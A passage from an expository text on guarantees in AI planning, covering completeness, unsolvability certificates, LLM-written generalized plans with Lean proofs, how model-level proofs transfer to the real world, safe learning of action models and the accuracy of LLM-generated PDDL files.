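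### Weaker promises

TWEAK's completeness is of this weaker kind. Chapman's theorem is that if TWEAK reports failure or does not halt, no solution exists. A user watching TWEAK run can learn that no solution exists only from a report of failure, because nobody can observe that a program will never halt. The theorem also relies on breadth-first search, which tries all shorter series of changes to a plan before longer ones. Chapman thought this search required too much computation for general use.

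TWEAK can run forever even on tiny problems. Chapman describes an unsolvable problem with two fluents, on which TWEAK builds longer and longer chains of steps that make first one fluent true and then the other. Two fluents give only four states, so forward search would finish almost at once. TWEAK searches through plans, of which there are infinitely many, and has no equivalent of forward search's list of visited states.

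*Turning an Action Formalism Into a Planner* (Hertzberg and Thiébaux, 1994) weakens soundness as well, requiring only "correctness in the limit". Given unlimited computation time, the planner must produce a plan that works. If it has to stop early, the plan may have flaws, but only ones that the user can predict or describe. For example, a robot moves a cup from a table to the floor, where it may land upright or tip over. A planner with little time might return a plan that works only if the cup lands upright. This could be more useful than no plan, provided the user knows about this limitation.

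Motion planners, which look for a collision-free path for a robot, often offer probabilistic completeness. A sampling-based motion planner picks random positions for the robot and connects pairs that it can move between without hitting anything. It is probabilistically complete if, whenever a path exists, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. The proofs usually assume that some path keeps a little distance from every obstacle. Suppose k small regions cover such a path, one sample in each region is enough to form a route, and each sample has probability p of landing in any given region. After m samples, the probability that some region is still empty is at most k(1 − p)ᵐ. For 10 regions with p = 1%, this is about 0.0004 after 1,000 samples. But the planner does not know k or p. If it finds nothing after a million samples, there may be no path, or there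 may be a gap so narrow that no sample has landed in it yet.

The same reasoning applies to a generator with a checker behind it, such as a language model whose plans go through a validator. The checker makes the combination sound, but the combination is complete only if the generator eventually proposes a valid plan for every solvable problem. Listing all action sequences in order of length meets this condition but is too slow to be practical. A language model might meet a weak form of it. If each attempt at a problem has at least some fixed probability ε > 0 of being valid, independently of earlier attempts, then the probability that k attempts all fail is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows. However, nobody has shown that such an ε exists for every solvable problem. If the plan is longer than the model's maximum output, as in the 60-bit counter, a model that has to write out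 every step has ε = 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure on 115 tasks in the study by Corrêa and colleagues is therefore not evidence that any of those tasks lacked a plan.

### A certificate that there is no plan

When a planner reports that no plan exists, there is no sequence of actions to run through a validator. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018) write in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning* that users then have "no choice but to trust the planner blindly". Planners do make this mistake. Madagascar, for example, ruled out plans that a verified planner could find. The organisers of the first competition for proving unsolvability worried that planners might guess, so they threatened to disqualify a planner from a whole domain for one false report.

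A year earlier, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, had proposed a better safeguard. The planner hands over a set of states S, and a separate program checks three things:

1. S contains the initial state.
2. S contains no goal state.
3. Every action that is applicable in a state in S leads to a state in S.

The set C left by an exhaustive search has these properties, so every unsolvable problem has a certificate. Conversely, the earlier induction shows that a problem with a certificate has no plan.

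C itself is usually far too large to hand over, but S may contain states that the agent can never reach, and a bigger set is often easier to describe. Suppose the user of the disk agent asks for low disk use with both files still in place. Let S be the set of states that satisfy

¬low-disk ∨ ¬present(paper) ∨ ¬present(cache).

The initial state is in S because disk use is not yet low. No goal state is in S, since a goal state makes all three parts of the formula false. Archiving the paper changes none of the three fluents, and deleting a file makes the formula true, so no action leads out of S. S has 14 states, but the agent can reach only 8 of them. With 1,000 files, the certificate would still be a single line with 1,001 parts, although the number of states would be enormous.

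Eriksson and colleagues show that a program can check such a certificate in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the certificate, if the planner writes it in a suitable form. They do not guarantee that the certificate is short. One suitable form is the Horn formula, a conjunction of clauses with at most one unnegated fluent each, and the formula for the disk is one. They also adapted a planner to produce certificates and found that the extra work was tolerable and that checking was feasible, though it took a lot of computation.

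The certificate that Abdulaziz and Kurz require from a SAT solver is narrower, because it covers only plans up to a chosen length h. In principle, h = 2ⁿ − 1 would cover every case, but the formula would be exponentially large. LeanPlan's proofs have a comparable limit. They do not certify that a problem is unsolvable, because its heuristics return ordinary numbers. Pereira and colleagues therefore use a very large number B in place of infinity, and the search discards any state whose estimate reaches B. LeanPlan also does not search if a task violates the assumptions behind its heuristic. This happened on three of the 1,170 tasks, and Scorpion solved one of them.

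### One program for every problem in a domain

A particular domain can be easy even when planning in general takes exponential time in the worst case. In Bylander's version of the blocks world, for instance, a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. A program like this, which takes any problem from one domain and returns a plan for it, is called a generalized plan. Researchers had usually tested such programs on examples or proved them complete by hand.

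Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write both the program and the proof in Lean. The theorem, for a program called solve, is that for every initial state s and goal g,

ValidInit(s) ∧ ValidGoal(s, g) → ValidPlan(solve(s, g), s) ∧ SatisfiesGoal(runPlan(solve(s, g), s), g).

ValidPlan here means only that the agent can carry out the plan from s, and runPlan computes the state in which the plan ends. The theorem is that if the initial state and the goal meet certain constraints, the program returns a plan that the agent can carry out and reaches the goal. This gives both soundness and completeness for infinitely many problems.

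Whether the theorem is true depends largely on the constraints. In the Spanner domain, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, picks up spanners on the way and tightens the nuts at the gate. Each spanner works only once. The constraints require, among other things, that the path has no loops, that all the nuts are loose at the start, and that there are at least as many spanners as nuts. Without the last constraint, some problems would have no plan, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved in Lean.

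Stein and colleagues wrote the constraints by hand, working from examples and the programs that generate benchmark problems. They regard this as part of stating the problem, because PDDL has no way to specify which problems in a domain matter. That seems reasonable, but it moves some of the risk to the person who writes the constraints. If the constraints are too narrow, the program may fail on problems the user cares about. If they contradict each other, no problem satisfies them and the theorem holds trivially for any program. Lean's kernel would accept the proof in both cases. Stein and colleagues also supplied invariants by hand, such as that every nut is always either tight or loose, and the language model had to prove that the actions preserve them.

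Stein and colleagues tried 13 domains and obtained proofs for 12. For seven, the model produced the whole proof in one piece, after some corrections. For the other six, its output stated that the proof was too complex to write at once, so they had it sketch the proof as a series of lemmas and repair these one by one. This worked for five of the six. The program and proof took between 9 and 54 minutes per domain, with Rovers the slowest. A partly different team led by Stein had already proved earlier programs complete by hand for every domain except Rovers.

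In the thirteenth domain, Transport, the model never completed a proof. The program may still solve every problem that meets the constraints, since a failed search for a proof is as inconclusive as a failed search for a plan. It solved every task in the easy and medium test sets of the 2023 competition, which is good evidence but doesn't prove that it always will.

Twelve out of 13 is far more than earlier automatic methods achieved, as they had succeeded only on simple cases such as deliveries with a single vehicle. But the selection was somewhat favourable. The model started from strategies that Stein and colleagues had already checked. The test also excluded four domains from the earlier project, one because language models struggle to find any general strategy for it, and two because it is hard to specify which of their problems are solvable, and without that specification there is no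 theorem to prove.

### Which plan the user gets

The theorem does not determine which plan `solve` returns. The program that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for Spanner picks up every usable spanner it passes. Suppose there are two loose nuts, ten usable spanners along the path, and D steps to walk. The man collects all ten spanners, uses two to tighten the nuts, and finishes after D + 12 actions with eight unused. He could have tightened both nuts in D + 4 actions by picking up only two spanners, which matches the lower bound that LeanPlan's heuristic gives for this problem. Both plans achieve the goal, which does not specify where the unused spanners should be, so a program that returned the shorter plan would satisfy the same theorem.

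## When does a proof about the model hold in the world?

The proofs so far are about the action model, but Shakey, the wheeled robot for which STRIPS made plans, had to carry them out in real rooms. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, recall that the state Shakey produced often differed from the one the planner predicted, because of errors in the world model, in the robot's effectors, or in both. A soundness proof rules out only plans that fail in the model, so ruling out these other failures requires further assumptions about the accuracy of the model and the reliability of the effectors.

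### The transfer result

We can treat both the model and the world as sets of transitions, where (s, a, s′) means that action a can lead from state s to state s′. Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, call one model sound with respect to another if all its transitions belong to the other, and complete if it contains all of the other's transitions. If the other model is the world, described with the same fluents, then a sound action model contains only transitions that can occur in the world, and a complete one contains every transition that can.

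Suppose that

1. the planner is sound;
2. the initial state is correct, so the world really starts in s₀;
3. the action model is sound;
4. the world is deterministic, so an action has only one possible outcome in a given state;
5. the world is static, so nothing changes except through the agent's actions;
6. the agent carries out the plan exactly as written.

Then the stated goal holds in the world when the agent finishes.

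To prove this, let a₁, …, aₙ be the plan and s₀, …, sₙ the states that the transition rule gives for it. We show by induction that the world is in sᵢ after i actions. For i = 0, this is premise 2. Suppose it holds for i. By premise 5, the world is still in sᵢ when the agent starts its next action, and by premise 6 that action is aᵢ₊₁. The plan is valid by premise 1, so the model contains the transition (sᵢ, aᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁). By premise 3 this transition also occurs in the world, so the agent can carry out the action and the world may end up in sᵢ₊₁. By premise 4 it cannot end up in any other state. After n actions the world is therefore in sₙ, which satisfies the goal by premise 1.

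Without any one of the premises, the disk agent can fail:

| False premise | What might happen on the disk |
|---|---|
| Sound planner | The planner returns archive(paper), which leaves disk use high |
| Correct initial state | The plan is delete(cache), but the cache is already gone |
| Sound action model | The cache is read-only, so the agent cannot delete it |
| Deterministic world | The deletion sometimes gets stuck halfway |
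| Static world | A download fills the space again between two steps |
| Execution as written | The agent deletes a different file with a similar name |

A particular plan can work under weaker assumptions than the theorem's. Fikes and Nilsson's execution monitor worked backwards from the goal and the preconditions to compute, for each point in a plan, a "kernel" of statements that must be true there for the remaining steps to succeed. For the plan archive(paper), delete(paper), the kernel before each step is just present(paper), so the plan would still work if the description of the cache were completely wrong. But a guarantee for every plan that the planner might return needs the whole model to be sound.

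### When an action can have several outcomes

A sound action model is not enough without premise 4, which is easy to overlook. Suppose that deleting the cache either works or changes nothing, and the model contains only the first outcome. The model is sound by definition because that outcome does occur in the world, but a plan that depends on the deletion will sometimes fail. If each step independently has a 95% chance of going as modelled, a 20-step plan goes as modelled with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

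Without premise 4, the agent must be able to carry out every action the model permits, and the model must contain every outcome such an action can have in the world. The second condition is a form of completeness, restricted to the actions the model permits. The planner must also return a plan that reaches the goal whichever outcomes occur. The induction then works with the set of states the world might be in, instead of the single state sᵢ.

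### When "no plan exists" carries over

A correct report that no plan exists in the model also holds in the world if the action model is complete, the initial state is correct and the world is static. Suppose some sequence of actions could reach the goal in the world. A complete model contains every transition in that sequence, so the transitions form a path in the model from s₀ to a goal state, which contradicts the report. The argument holds even if actions are nondeterministic, because a single path is enough for the contradiction. It can fail if the world is not static, since another program might free the space while the agent does nothing.

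An earlier certificate showed that the disk agent cannot get low disk use with both files still in place. This is correct if the agent has only the three actions in the model. If it can also compress the paper, the user's problem has a solution. Everything in the action model would still be true, and a verified checker would still accept the certificate, but the user would be wrongly told that no solution exists. A complete action model has to include everything the agent could do, but people who write models usually include only the actions they expect to be useful.

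Adding preconditions to be safe removes transitions from the model, which can help make it sound but can also make it incomplete. Aineto and Scala mention the extreme case, in which each action requires every fluent to be both true and false. Such a model has no transitions, so it is trivially sound, and a planner that uses it will report that no plan exists unless the goal already holds. A complete model contains a plan whenever one exists in the world, but plans found in it may not work. Plans and reports that no plan exists are both guaranteed to hold in the world only if the model has exactly the world's transitions.

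### What an action description must satisfy

Fikes and Nilsson admit that STRIPS's solution to the frame problem was "vague and flawed", and credit Lifschitz with providing a satisfactory semantics many years later. In *On the Semantics of STRIPS* (1987), Lifschitz asks when a precondition, an add list and a delete list correctly describe an action. He treats the action itself as a function f from world states to world states, which can contain far more detail than the planner's fluents.

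His first attempt at a definition requires that every sentence that is true before the action, and is not on the delete list, is still true afterwards. This is too strict. Before the agent deletes the cache, the sentence "disk use is not low" is true. Afterwards it is false, and nobody put it on the delete list. Any change makes countless compound sentences false, and no delete list can contain them all. Lifschitz therefore applies the requirement only to atomic sentences, which here are the fluents. For the disk, his condition is that in every state of the world where the preconditions are true,

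- the agent can carry out the action;
- every fluent that was true before, and is not on the delete list, is true afterwards;
- every fluent on the add list is true afterwards.

If every action meets this condition and the initial description is true, the agent can carry out any plan the system accepts, and every fluent in the computed final state is true. The proof is again by induction on the length of the plan.

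The theorem requires the initial description to be true, but not complete. If the paper already has a backup that the description omits, all seven short plans for the disk still work, because neither the actions nor the goal require any fluent to be false. But if the description includes a cache that no longer exists, delete(cache) fails. *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2011) also proves soundness in Lifschitz's sense for descriptions that leave some fluents open. In its example, an action runs the typesetting program LaTeX when the description does not determine whether the citations will come out right. Applying the action then gives a contradiction, so the planner cannot rely on either outcome.

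Under the closed-world assumption, a missing fluent counts as false, so omissions can also be errors. *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, one of the Isabelle files in *AI Planning Languages Semantics*, adds two conditions for this case: false fluents stay false unless the action adds them, and deleted fluents become false unless the action also adds them. The file's machine-checked proof of Lifschitz's theorem has explicit assumptions about the initial description, the actions and the plan. Determinism and a static world are built into the definitions instead, so they don't appear in the list of assumptions. An action is a function, so it has at most one result, and a plan is a composition of such functions, so nothing can happen between actions.

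### Saying what stays the same

McCarthy and Hayes introduced the frame problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). To prove that one person could start a telephone conversation with another, they had to add the hypothesis that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They noted that n actions and m fluents might require mn such statements.

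The disk has three actions and four fluents, so there are 12 action-fluent pairs. The add and delete lists record five changes, so a description in ordinary logic needs seven more statements that an action leaves a fluent unchanged. McCarthy's note *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus* (1985) shows how a single axiom, the transition rule written in logic, can replace those seven statements. But this axiom is about the planner's database of statements. McCarthy suggests a second axiom, that whatever is in the database holds, to connect the database with what is true. The transfer result gives conditions under which this second axiom is correct.

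The convention saves writing, but it makes omissions more dangerous. Suppose the archive tool moves the paper to tape instead of copying it, and the modeller forgets to put present(paper) on its delete list. According to the model, the agent can archive the paper and then delete it. In the world, the deletion fails because the paper is no longer on the disk. With STRIPS lists, the omission amounts to asserting that the paper stays on the disk, whereas in ordinary logic, saying nothing about whether archiving removes the paper would only leave the modeller unable to prove that the plan works.

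McCarthy also tried to express the convention in logic as a default, so that fluents persist unless something abnormal happens, with as few abnormalities as possible. Hanks and McDermott (1987), in *Nonmonotonic Logic and Temporal Projection*, showed that this can give the wrong answer. In their example, somebody loads a gun, waits and shoots at a person. The theory allows the expected story, in which the person dies, but it also allows one in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives, because both stories contain the same number of abnormalities. STRIPS avoids this problem because it computes states forwards in time, so a loaded gun stays loaded until some action changes it.

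### Preconditions nobody listed

In the model, deleting the cache requires only that the cache is present. On a real disk, the agent also needs permission, the file must not be locked by another program, and the disk must be writable. Lifschitz's condition covers every state of the world in which the listed preconditions are true, including states in which the cache is locked, so a single such state makes the description of delete(cache) unsound.

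McCarthy called this the qualification problem. *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. More conditions always come to mind, and writing them all down is impractical. A full list also wouldn't be much use, because the agent would have to find out whether each condition holds. For example, if the modeller adds a fluent locked(cache) and makes its being false a precondition, the description of the initial state has to give its value correctly.

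McCarthy proposed circumscription, a rule for assuming that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. The agent can then conclude that it can delete the cache, and withdraw the conclusion if it learns of a lock. This seems close to what people do, but unlike the deductions in the soundness proofs, a conclusion by circumscription may no longer hold when premises are added. A modeller could restore the deduction by restricting the theorem to disks with nothing unusual about them, but somebody would then have to establish that the disk in question is one of them.

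### Indirect effects

The disk model treats low-disk as an effect of deleting a file, but it actually depends on total disk use. Suppose the disk is 92% full, each file takes up 4%, and the archive tool writes its copy to the same disk instead of tape. Deleting one file lowers disk use to 88%, below the user's limit of 90%, but archiving the paper raises it by 4 percentage points.

Of the seven valid plans with at most two steps, the four that only delete files still work. The other three are the only ones that back up the paper. They archive it and delete one file, in either order, and all leave the disk at 92%.

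Adding low-disk to the delete list of archive(paper) doesn't help much. It correctly rules out deleting the cache and then archiving the paper, but the reverse order still counts as a valid plan, because delete(cache) makes low-disk true whatever else is on the disk. In fact, after the backup, the agent has to delete both files to get back to 88%. A correct model needs effects that depend on the state, or a definition of low-disk in terms of total disk usage.

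An action changes some fluents directly and others as a consequence, and a modeller who lists its effects has to foresee them all. AI researchers call this the ramification problem. McCarthy's note gives an example from the blocks world, where a block is clear if nothing is on it. The planner can work out this fluent from the blocks' positions when needed. If the database stores it instead, every action that moves a block has to update it.

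Adding a true statement can therefore make a working description fail, a point McCarthy attributes to Lifschitz. The original disk description gives the right result after delete(cache). But if a user adds the fluent over-90 to the initial state because the disk is at 92%, the computed state after delete(cache) incorrectly contains over-90 as well as low-disk, since no action has over-90 on its delete list.

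### Can a proof reach the world at all?

Two critics of program verification argued in the 1980s that no proof can show that an action model is correct, however much effort goes into it.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with a false alarm in October 1960, when an American early-warning system reported a Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. A proof that the program met its specification would not have prevented this if the specification did not allow for the moon. Smith argues that a specification is itself a description, and one of his examples is close to a planning problem. The specification is to deliver milk to every shop by the shortest route, and the program is a list of turns and stops. A proof can show that the list fits the specification, but both are based on a model of the town, and the proof does not address how that model relates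 to the actual streets. Every model must leave things out to be useful, so the truck may encounter conditions that the model omits.

Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification* that mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm, or about a program on an abstract machine whose behaviour follows from its definition. What a physical computer does when it runs the program depends on physical causes, so claims about it need empirical evidence. Smith's argument applies mainly to the transfer result's premises about the initial state, the actions and outside change. Fetzer's applies to the execution of the plan and to the planner, which is a program running on a physical computer.

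The general version of Lifschitz's theorem proved in Isabelle assumes that the action descriptions are sound relative to some function f. A second theorem in the same file shows that PDDL descriptions satisfy this assumption when f is the function computed from their add and delete lists. Because the lists define the transitions they are checked against, this second theorem would also hold for a disk model in which deleting files fills the disk.

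Ten computer scientists, among them Ardis, Basili and Gries, responded angrily to Fetzer's article in a 1989 letter to the journal, protesting that he was attacking a claim that verification researchers did not make. They knew that a proof does not cover faults in the hardware. Dobson and Randell (1989), in *Program Verification*, replied in effect that the public had been given a different impression. Both points can be true, and the second matters more to someone who buys a "provably correct" system without reading the theorem.

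In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise argued that the gap Fetzer described exists wherever people apply mathematics. An engineer's calculation is about an idealised bridge, and it is a mistake to confuse this with the bridge itself, but that does not make the calculation useless. In *An Approach to Systems Verification* (1989), Bevier, Hunt and colleagues proved a chain of correctness results from a simple programming language through an assembler down to a description of a processor's logic gates. This removes many places where an error could go unnoticed. The chain still ends in a description, so it does not refute Fetzer, but it leaves much less to test.

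Smith and Fetzer seem right that no proof about an action model can establish that the model fits the disk. But the transfer result is still a valid theorem, so good evidence for its premises is good evidence for its conclusion. The theorem can't justify more confidence in the conclusion than we have in the premises taken together, and our confidence in most of the premises comes from measurement and experience.

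The theorem is also useful when a plan fails. In *DPOCL*, a 1994 paper about planning explanations for a human listener, Young and Moore argue that such planners should be sound and complete, but note that a sound planner's plans can still fail. Most earlier work in their field used an unsound action model, which assumed that listeners believe whatever a speaker asserts. If a sound planner's explanation fails to convince the listener, at least one of the other premises is false, and Young and Moore point out that the plan's causal links help to find the fault. Suppose the disk agent carries out archive(paper) and then delete(cache), and disk use is still high. The link that supplies low-disk starts at delete(cache), so the user should check whether that deletion freed as much space as the model assumed, and whether anything has written to the disk since.

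## Can the accuracy of an action model be guaranteed?

The transfer result requires a sound action model, and evidence that a model is sound has to come from observing the world. One approach is to build the model from observations. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, consider an agent that has no action model and cannot risk experimenting, such as a team of nanobots delivering a drug inside a patient. The agent has records of earlier successful runs, perhaps controlled by a human, which give the full state before and after every action. Stern and Juba show how to turn these records into a sound action model under certain assumptions.

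### Learning from three observations

Take the disk agent again and add a fifth fluent, locked(cache). In the world, the agent can delete the cache if it is present and not locked, but the learner doesn't know this. It has records of delete(cache) from three occasions, which began in these states:

| Observation | present(paper) | present(cache) | backup(paper) | low-disk | locked(cache) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
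| 1 | true | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | true | true | true | false | false |
| 3 | false | true | true | false | false |

Each time, the cache was gone afterwards, disk use was low, and nothing else had changed.

The learner first treats the whole state before observation 1 as the precondition. It then drops every condition that was false on a later occasion, because the action worked without it. Observation 2 removes the condition that the paper has no backup, and observation 3 removes the condition that the paper is present. Three conditions remain: the cache is present, disk use is not low, and the cache is not locked. The learner includes only the recorded changes as effects, so in its model the action removes the cache and makes disk use low.

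If we write a state as the set of all fluents and negated fluents that are true in it, the learned description of an action a is

pre(a) = ⋂ s and eff(a) = ⋃ (s′ − s),

where the intersection and the union run over all observations (s, a, s′).

The condition about the lock is correct, and a human modeller might well have forgotten it. The condition about disk use is wrong. It remained because in these records people deleted the cache only when the disk was full.

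A wrong precondition of this kind cannot make a plan fail. The learner keeps every real precondition, because each was true whenever the action worked, so the agent can carry out any action the learned model permits. Every learned effect is real, because the action made that change at least once. The learner can miss a real effect only if the fluent already had the resulting value before the action in every observation. It then keeps that value as a precondition, so the missed effect changes nothing when the model permits the action. For example, deleting the cache might also clear its lock. The three observations cannot rule this out, but the model permits deletion only when there is no lock, so the missed effect makes no difference.

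The learned model therefore predicts the right next state for every action it permits. Any sound planner can use it, and the resulting plans will work in the world if the transfer result's other premises hold.

### Solvable tasks that the learner gives up

Suppose a user wants to delete the cache from a disk whose use is already below the limit. One action would do it, but the learned model permits that action only when disk use is at or above the limit, so a complete planner reports that no plan exists. An action that the records never show being carried out is missing from the model altogether.

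*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) proves that no other safe learner can do better with the same data. We would see the same three observations if the cache could be deleted only from a full disk. A model that permitted deletion at low disk use would then be unsound, and the learner cannot tell whether this is the case.

More data helps, and Stern and Juba calculate how much is enough. Let |A| be the number of actions, |X| the number of state variables and d the largest number of values a variable can take. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model can solve a new problem with probability at least 1 − ε if the number m of observed runs satisfies

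m ≥ (2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ)).

For the disk, with three actions, five fluents and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to 991 runs.

Part of the bound covers actions that never appear in the data. The learner can omit any action that occurs in a fraction of runs smaller than ε/(2|A|), because all such actions together matter in at most ε/2 of the problems. A more common action is absent from all m runs with probability at most (1 − ε/(2|A|))ᵐ, which is about 0.00025 for the disk. The rest of the bound covers preconditions that are still too strict.

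The bound assumes that the observed runs are independent and that new problems come from the same distribution as the old ones. If every run took place on a full disk, for example, the bound does not apply to problems with a half-empty disk. The safety proof does not assume that the distribution stays the same, so when the problems change, the planner may find fewer plans, but those it finds still work.

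Stern and Juba's learner treats delete(paper) and delete(cache) as unrelated actions. Juba and colleagues learn action schemas instead, so observing one deletion also gives evidence about the other. The number of runs required depends on the size of the schemas, not the number of objects. In twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, at most two runs were enough to recover the real model.

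Later work relaxes the restrictions on the actions:

- *Numbers.* *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) allows preconditions that are linear inequalities. The learned precondition is the convex hull of the states in which the action worked. With a single quantity, this is an interval: if archiving has worked with 5 GB and with 40 GB of free space, the model permits it for anything in between.
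- *Conditional effects.* *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) constructs problems on which no safe model can permit the action that achieves a goal until the learner has seen an example with that goal. Any safe learner then needs examples of at least three quarters of the possible goals.
- *Chance.* Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, allow random outcomes. The guarantee becomes relative: with high probability, the learned model reaches the goal almost as often as the policies that produced the observations, or more often.

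### Keeping every consistent model

The three observations leave 16 possible descriptions of delete(cache). Its real preconditions could be any of the eight subsets of the three conditions that the learner kept, and for each subset the action may or may not clear the lock. Aineto and Scala keep this whole set of consistent models, which machine-learning researchers call a version space. Their algorithm stores only the limits of the set, which are the strictest and most lenient preconditions and the smallest and largest sets of effects.

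This allows the algorithm to learn from failures too. Suppose the agent tries to delete a locked cache from a full disk and fails. At least one real precondition must have been false, and of the three candidates only "not locked" was, so it must be a precondition. If the agent also fails to delete an unlocked cache that isn't there, again from a full disk, then the cache must have to be present. The only remaining question is whether disk use has to be high, and a single attempt to delete an unlocked cache from a half-empty disk would answer it, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

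Aineto and Scala derive two models from the limits. The sound model combines the strictest preconditions with the smallest effects, as Stern and Juba do, and contains exactly the transitions on which all consistent models agree. The complete model contains every transition that occurs in at least one consistent model. It therefore needs alternative sets of preconditions for the same action, and several possible outcomes where the consistent models disagree about the result.

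An agent can use the two models together. A plan from the sound model will work, and if the complete model has no plan, the task cannot be solved. If only the complete model has a plan, the agent cannot tell from the data whether the task is solvable. An example is deleting the cache from a half-empty disk when no one has tried it yet.

Aineto and Scala tested how well each model separated transitions that work from attempts that fail on four benchmark domains. They first made the domains harder by giving the actions extra parameters, because in the original versions the second problem already supplied nearly all the distinct transitions. The result that two runs are enough is therefore partly due to how simple the benchmarks are. In the harder versions, the complete model generally did better early on, and the sound model later overtook it.

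### What the learners take for granted

In their basic form, both approaches share several assumptions:

- The records show the complete state, without errors.
- Each action has a single outcome, and its preconditions and effects are simple lists of fluents or their negations.
- Only the agent's action changes the state during an observation.
- The fluents include everything that the action depends on.

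Juba and colleagues consider their assumptions reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors.

The assumption about the fluents is the hardest to check. Suppose nobody had thought of the fluent locked(cache), and none of the caches in the records was locked. The learner would produce a model that permits deleting a locked cache, and a plan that tried to do so would fail.

Aineto and Scala's algorithm can sometimes detect the problem. If one deletion works and another fails in states with the same description, no model under consideration fits both results. Either the records contain errors or the true model is outside the set, for example because a fluent is missing. But the algorithm can't detect the problem if the records include no locked caches. Learning can therefore find preconditions that a modeller forgot to list, but only among the conditions that somebody decided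 to record.

### Planning with known doubts

A modeller without suitable records may still know which parts of the model are doubtful. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) lets the modeller mark preconditions and effects as merely possible, each with a probability. K such marks give 2ᴷ candidate models. A plan's robustness is the total probability of the candidates in which it reaches the goal.

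Uncertainty about whether an action model is accurate differs from randomness in an action's outcomes. In one example, a robot's gripper may have a fault that prevents it from lifting heavy balls. If it has the fault, every attempt to lift a heavy ball fails, so trying again doesn't help.

For the disk, let the goal be { low-disk, backup(paper) }, and return to the original four fluents. Suppose the modeller has two doubts about archive(paper). It might move the paper instead of copying it, which deletes present(paper), and it might write to the same disk, which deletes low-disk. This gives four candidate models. Consider three plans:

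- A: delete(cache), archive(paper)
- B: delete(cache), archive(paper), delete(paper)
- C: archive(paper), delete(cache)

| Archiving removes the paper | Archiving makes low-disk false | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | works | works | works |
| yes | no | works | works | works |
| no | yes | fails | works | works |
| yes | yes | fails | fails | works |
| | **Robustness** | **1/2** | **3/4** | **1** |

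In the second row, the last step of plan B cannot run because the paper is already gone. Nguyen and colleagues treat a failed action as one that changes nothing, so the goal still holds at the end. If a failed step made the whole plan fail, B's robustness would be 1/2. Robustness also depends on the probabilities the modeller assigns. If the modeller thinks archiving is 80% likely to make low-disk false and leaves the other doubt at 50%, A's robustness drops to 0.2 and B's to 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

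Plan C works in all four candidate models, although they disagree about whether the paper is still on the disk after archiving. A model containing only the transitions common to all four would not permit this plan. Requiring a robust plan can therefore keep working plans that insisting on a sound model would rule out.

However, a robustness of 1 is a guarantee only if one of the candidates is correct. For example, plan C failed on the disk that was 92% full, because the backup took up the space that the deletion freed. None of the four candidates describes disk use as a sum of file sizes, so the calculation does not account for this failure.

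### Models written by language models

A user can also ask a language model to write the PDDL files and then pass them to a classical planner, but the planner is sound only for the problem the files describe.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) calls specification the bottleneck for safe agents, citing a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL are semantically correct. These figures are the scores of two 2024 models in *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), so they don't show the range of today's models. GPT-4o scored 24.8% without extra training, and Gemma 2 27B, a much smaller open model, scored 34.2% after fine-tuning on the task. Planetarium also doesn't test action models. The language model receives a correct domain file, which contains the actions, and writes only the problem file, which contains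 the initial state and the goal.

Of GPT-4o's problem files, 96.1% followed the syntax and 94.4% had a solution. But for about 70% of the tasks, a planner could have returned a valid plan for a file that did not match the description. To find the mismatches, Zuo and colleagues turn the generated file and the correct one into graphs, add any facts that must be true in every reachable goal state, and test whether the graphs have the same structure. Some errors were superficial. The models often declared object types that the domain file did not use, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these declarations.

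Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, provide newer figures, also for problem files. They tested small open models on 1,000 problems from 13 domains. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Setting | Files with valid syntax | Of these, solvable | Plan agrees with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 76.3% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
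| Fine-tuned | 85.7% | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| Fine-tuned, with planner feedback | 84.9% | 80.7% | 81.2% |

Fine-tuning clearly helps, but the exact figures are doubtful. After fine-tuning, 80.1% of 85.7%, or about 69%, of the files were solvable. Jiang and colleagues selected test problems that have solutions, so by their definitions the share of agreeing plans should not exceed 69%. Comparing plans is also a weaker test than Planetarium's, because two different goals can lead to the same plan. The task descriptions came from fixed templates, which are easier to translate than a user's own words.

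With planner feedback, the language model gets up to five rounds to repair a file that has syntax errors or no solution. In one case, the model added a missing road between two places, which was right because the description mentioned the road. But the feedback cannot show that a solvable file is wrong. And if a user's task has no solution, repairing the file until it has one would make the file wrong.

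### Testing a generated action model

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAR*, had language models write the actions themselves, for 30 planning domains involving drones. With their best method, a planner solved 95.19% of 270 problems in the generated domains. They point out that this shows only that a plan exists in the generated model. To test whether the model is right, they compare it with a reference model written in advance, in both directions:

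1. They plan in the generated model and run the plan in the reference model, using VAL. A failure shows that the generated model permits something it should not, or predicts a wrong result.
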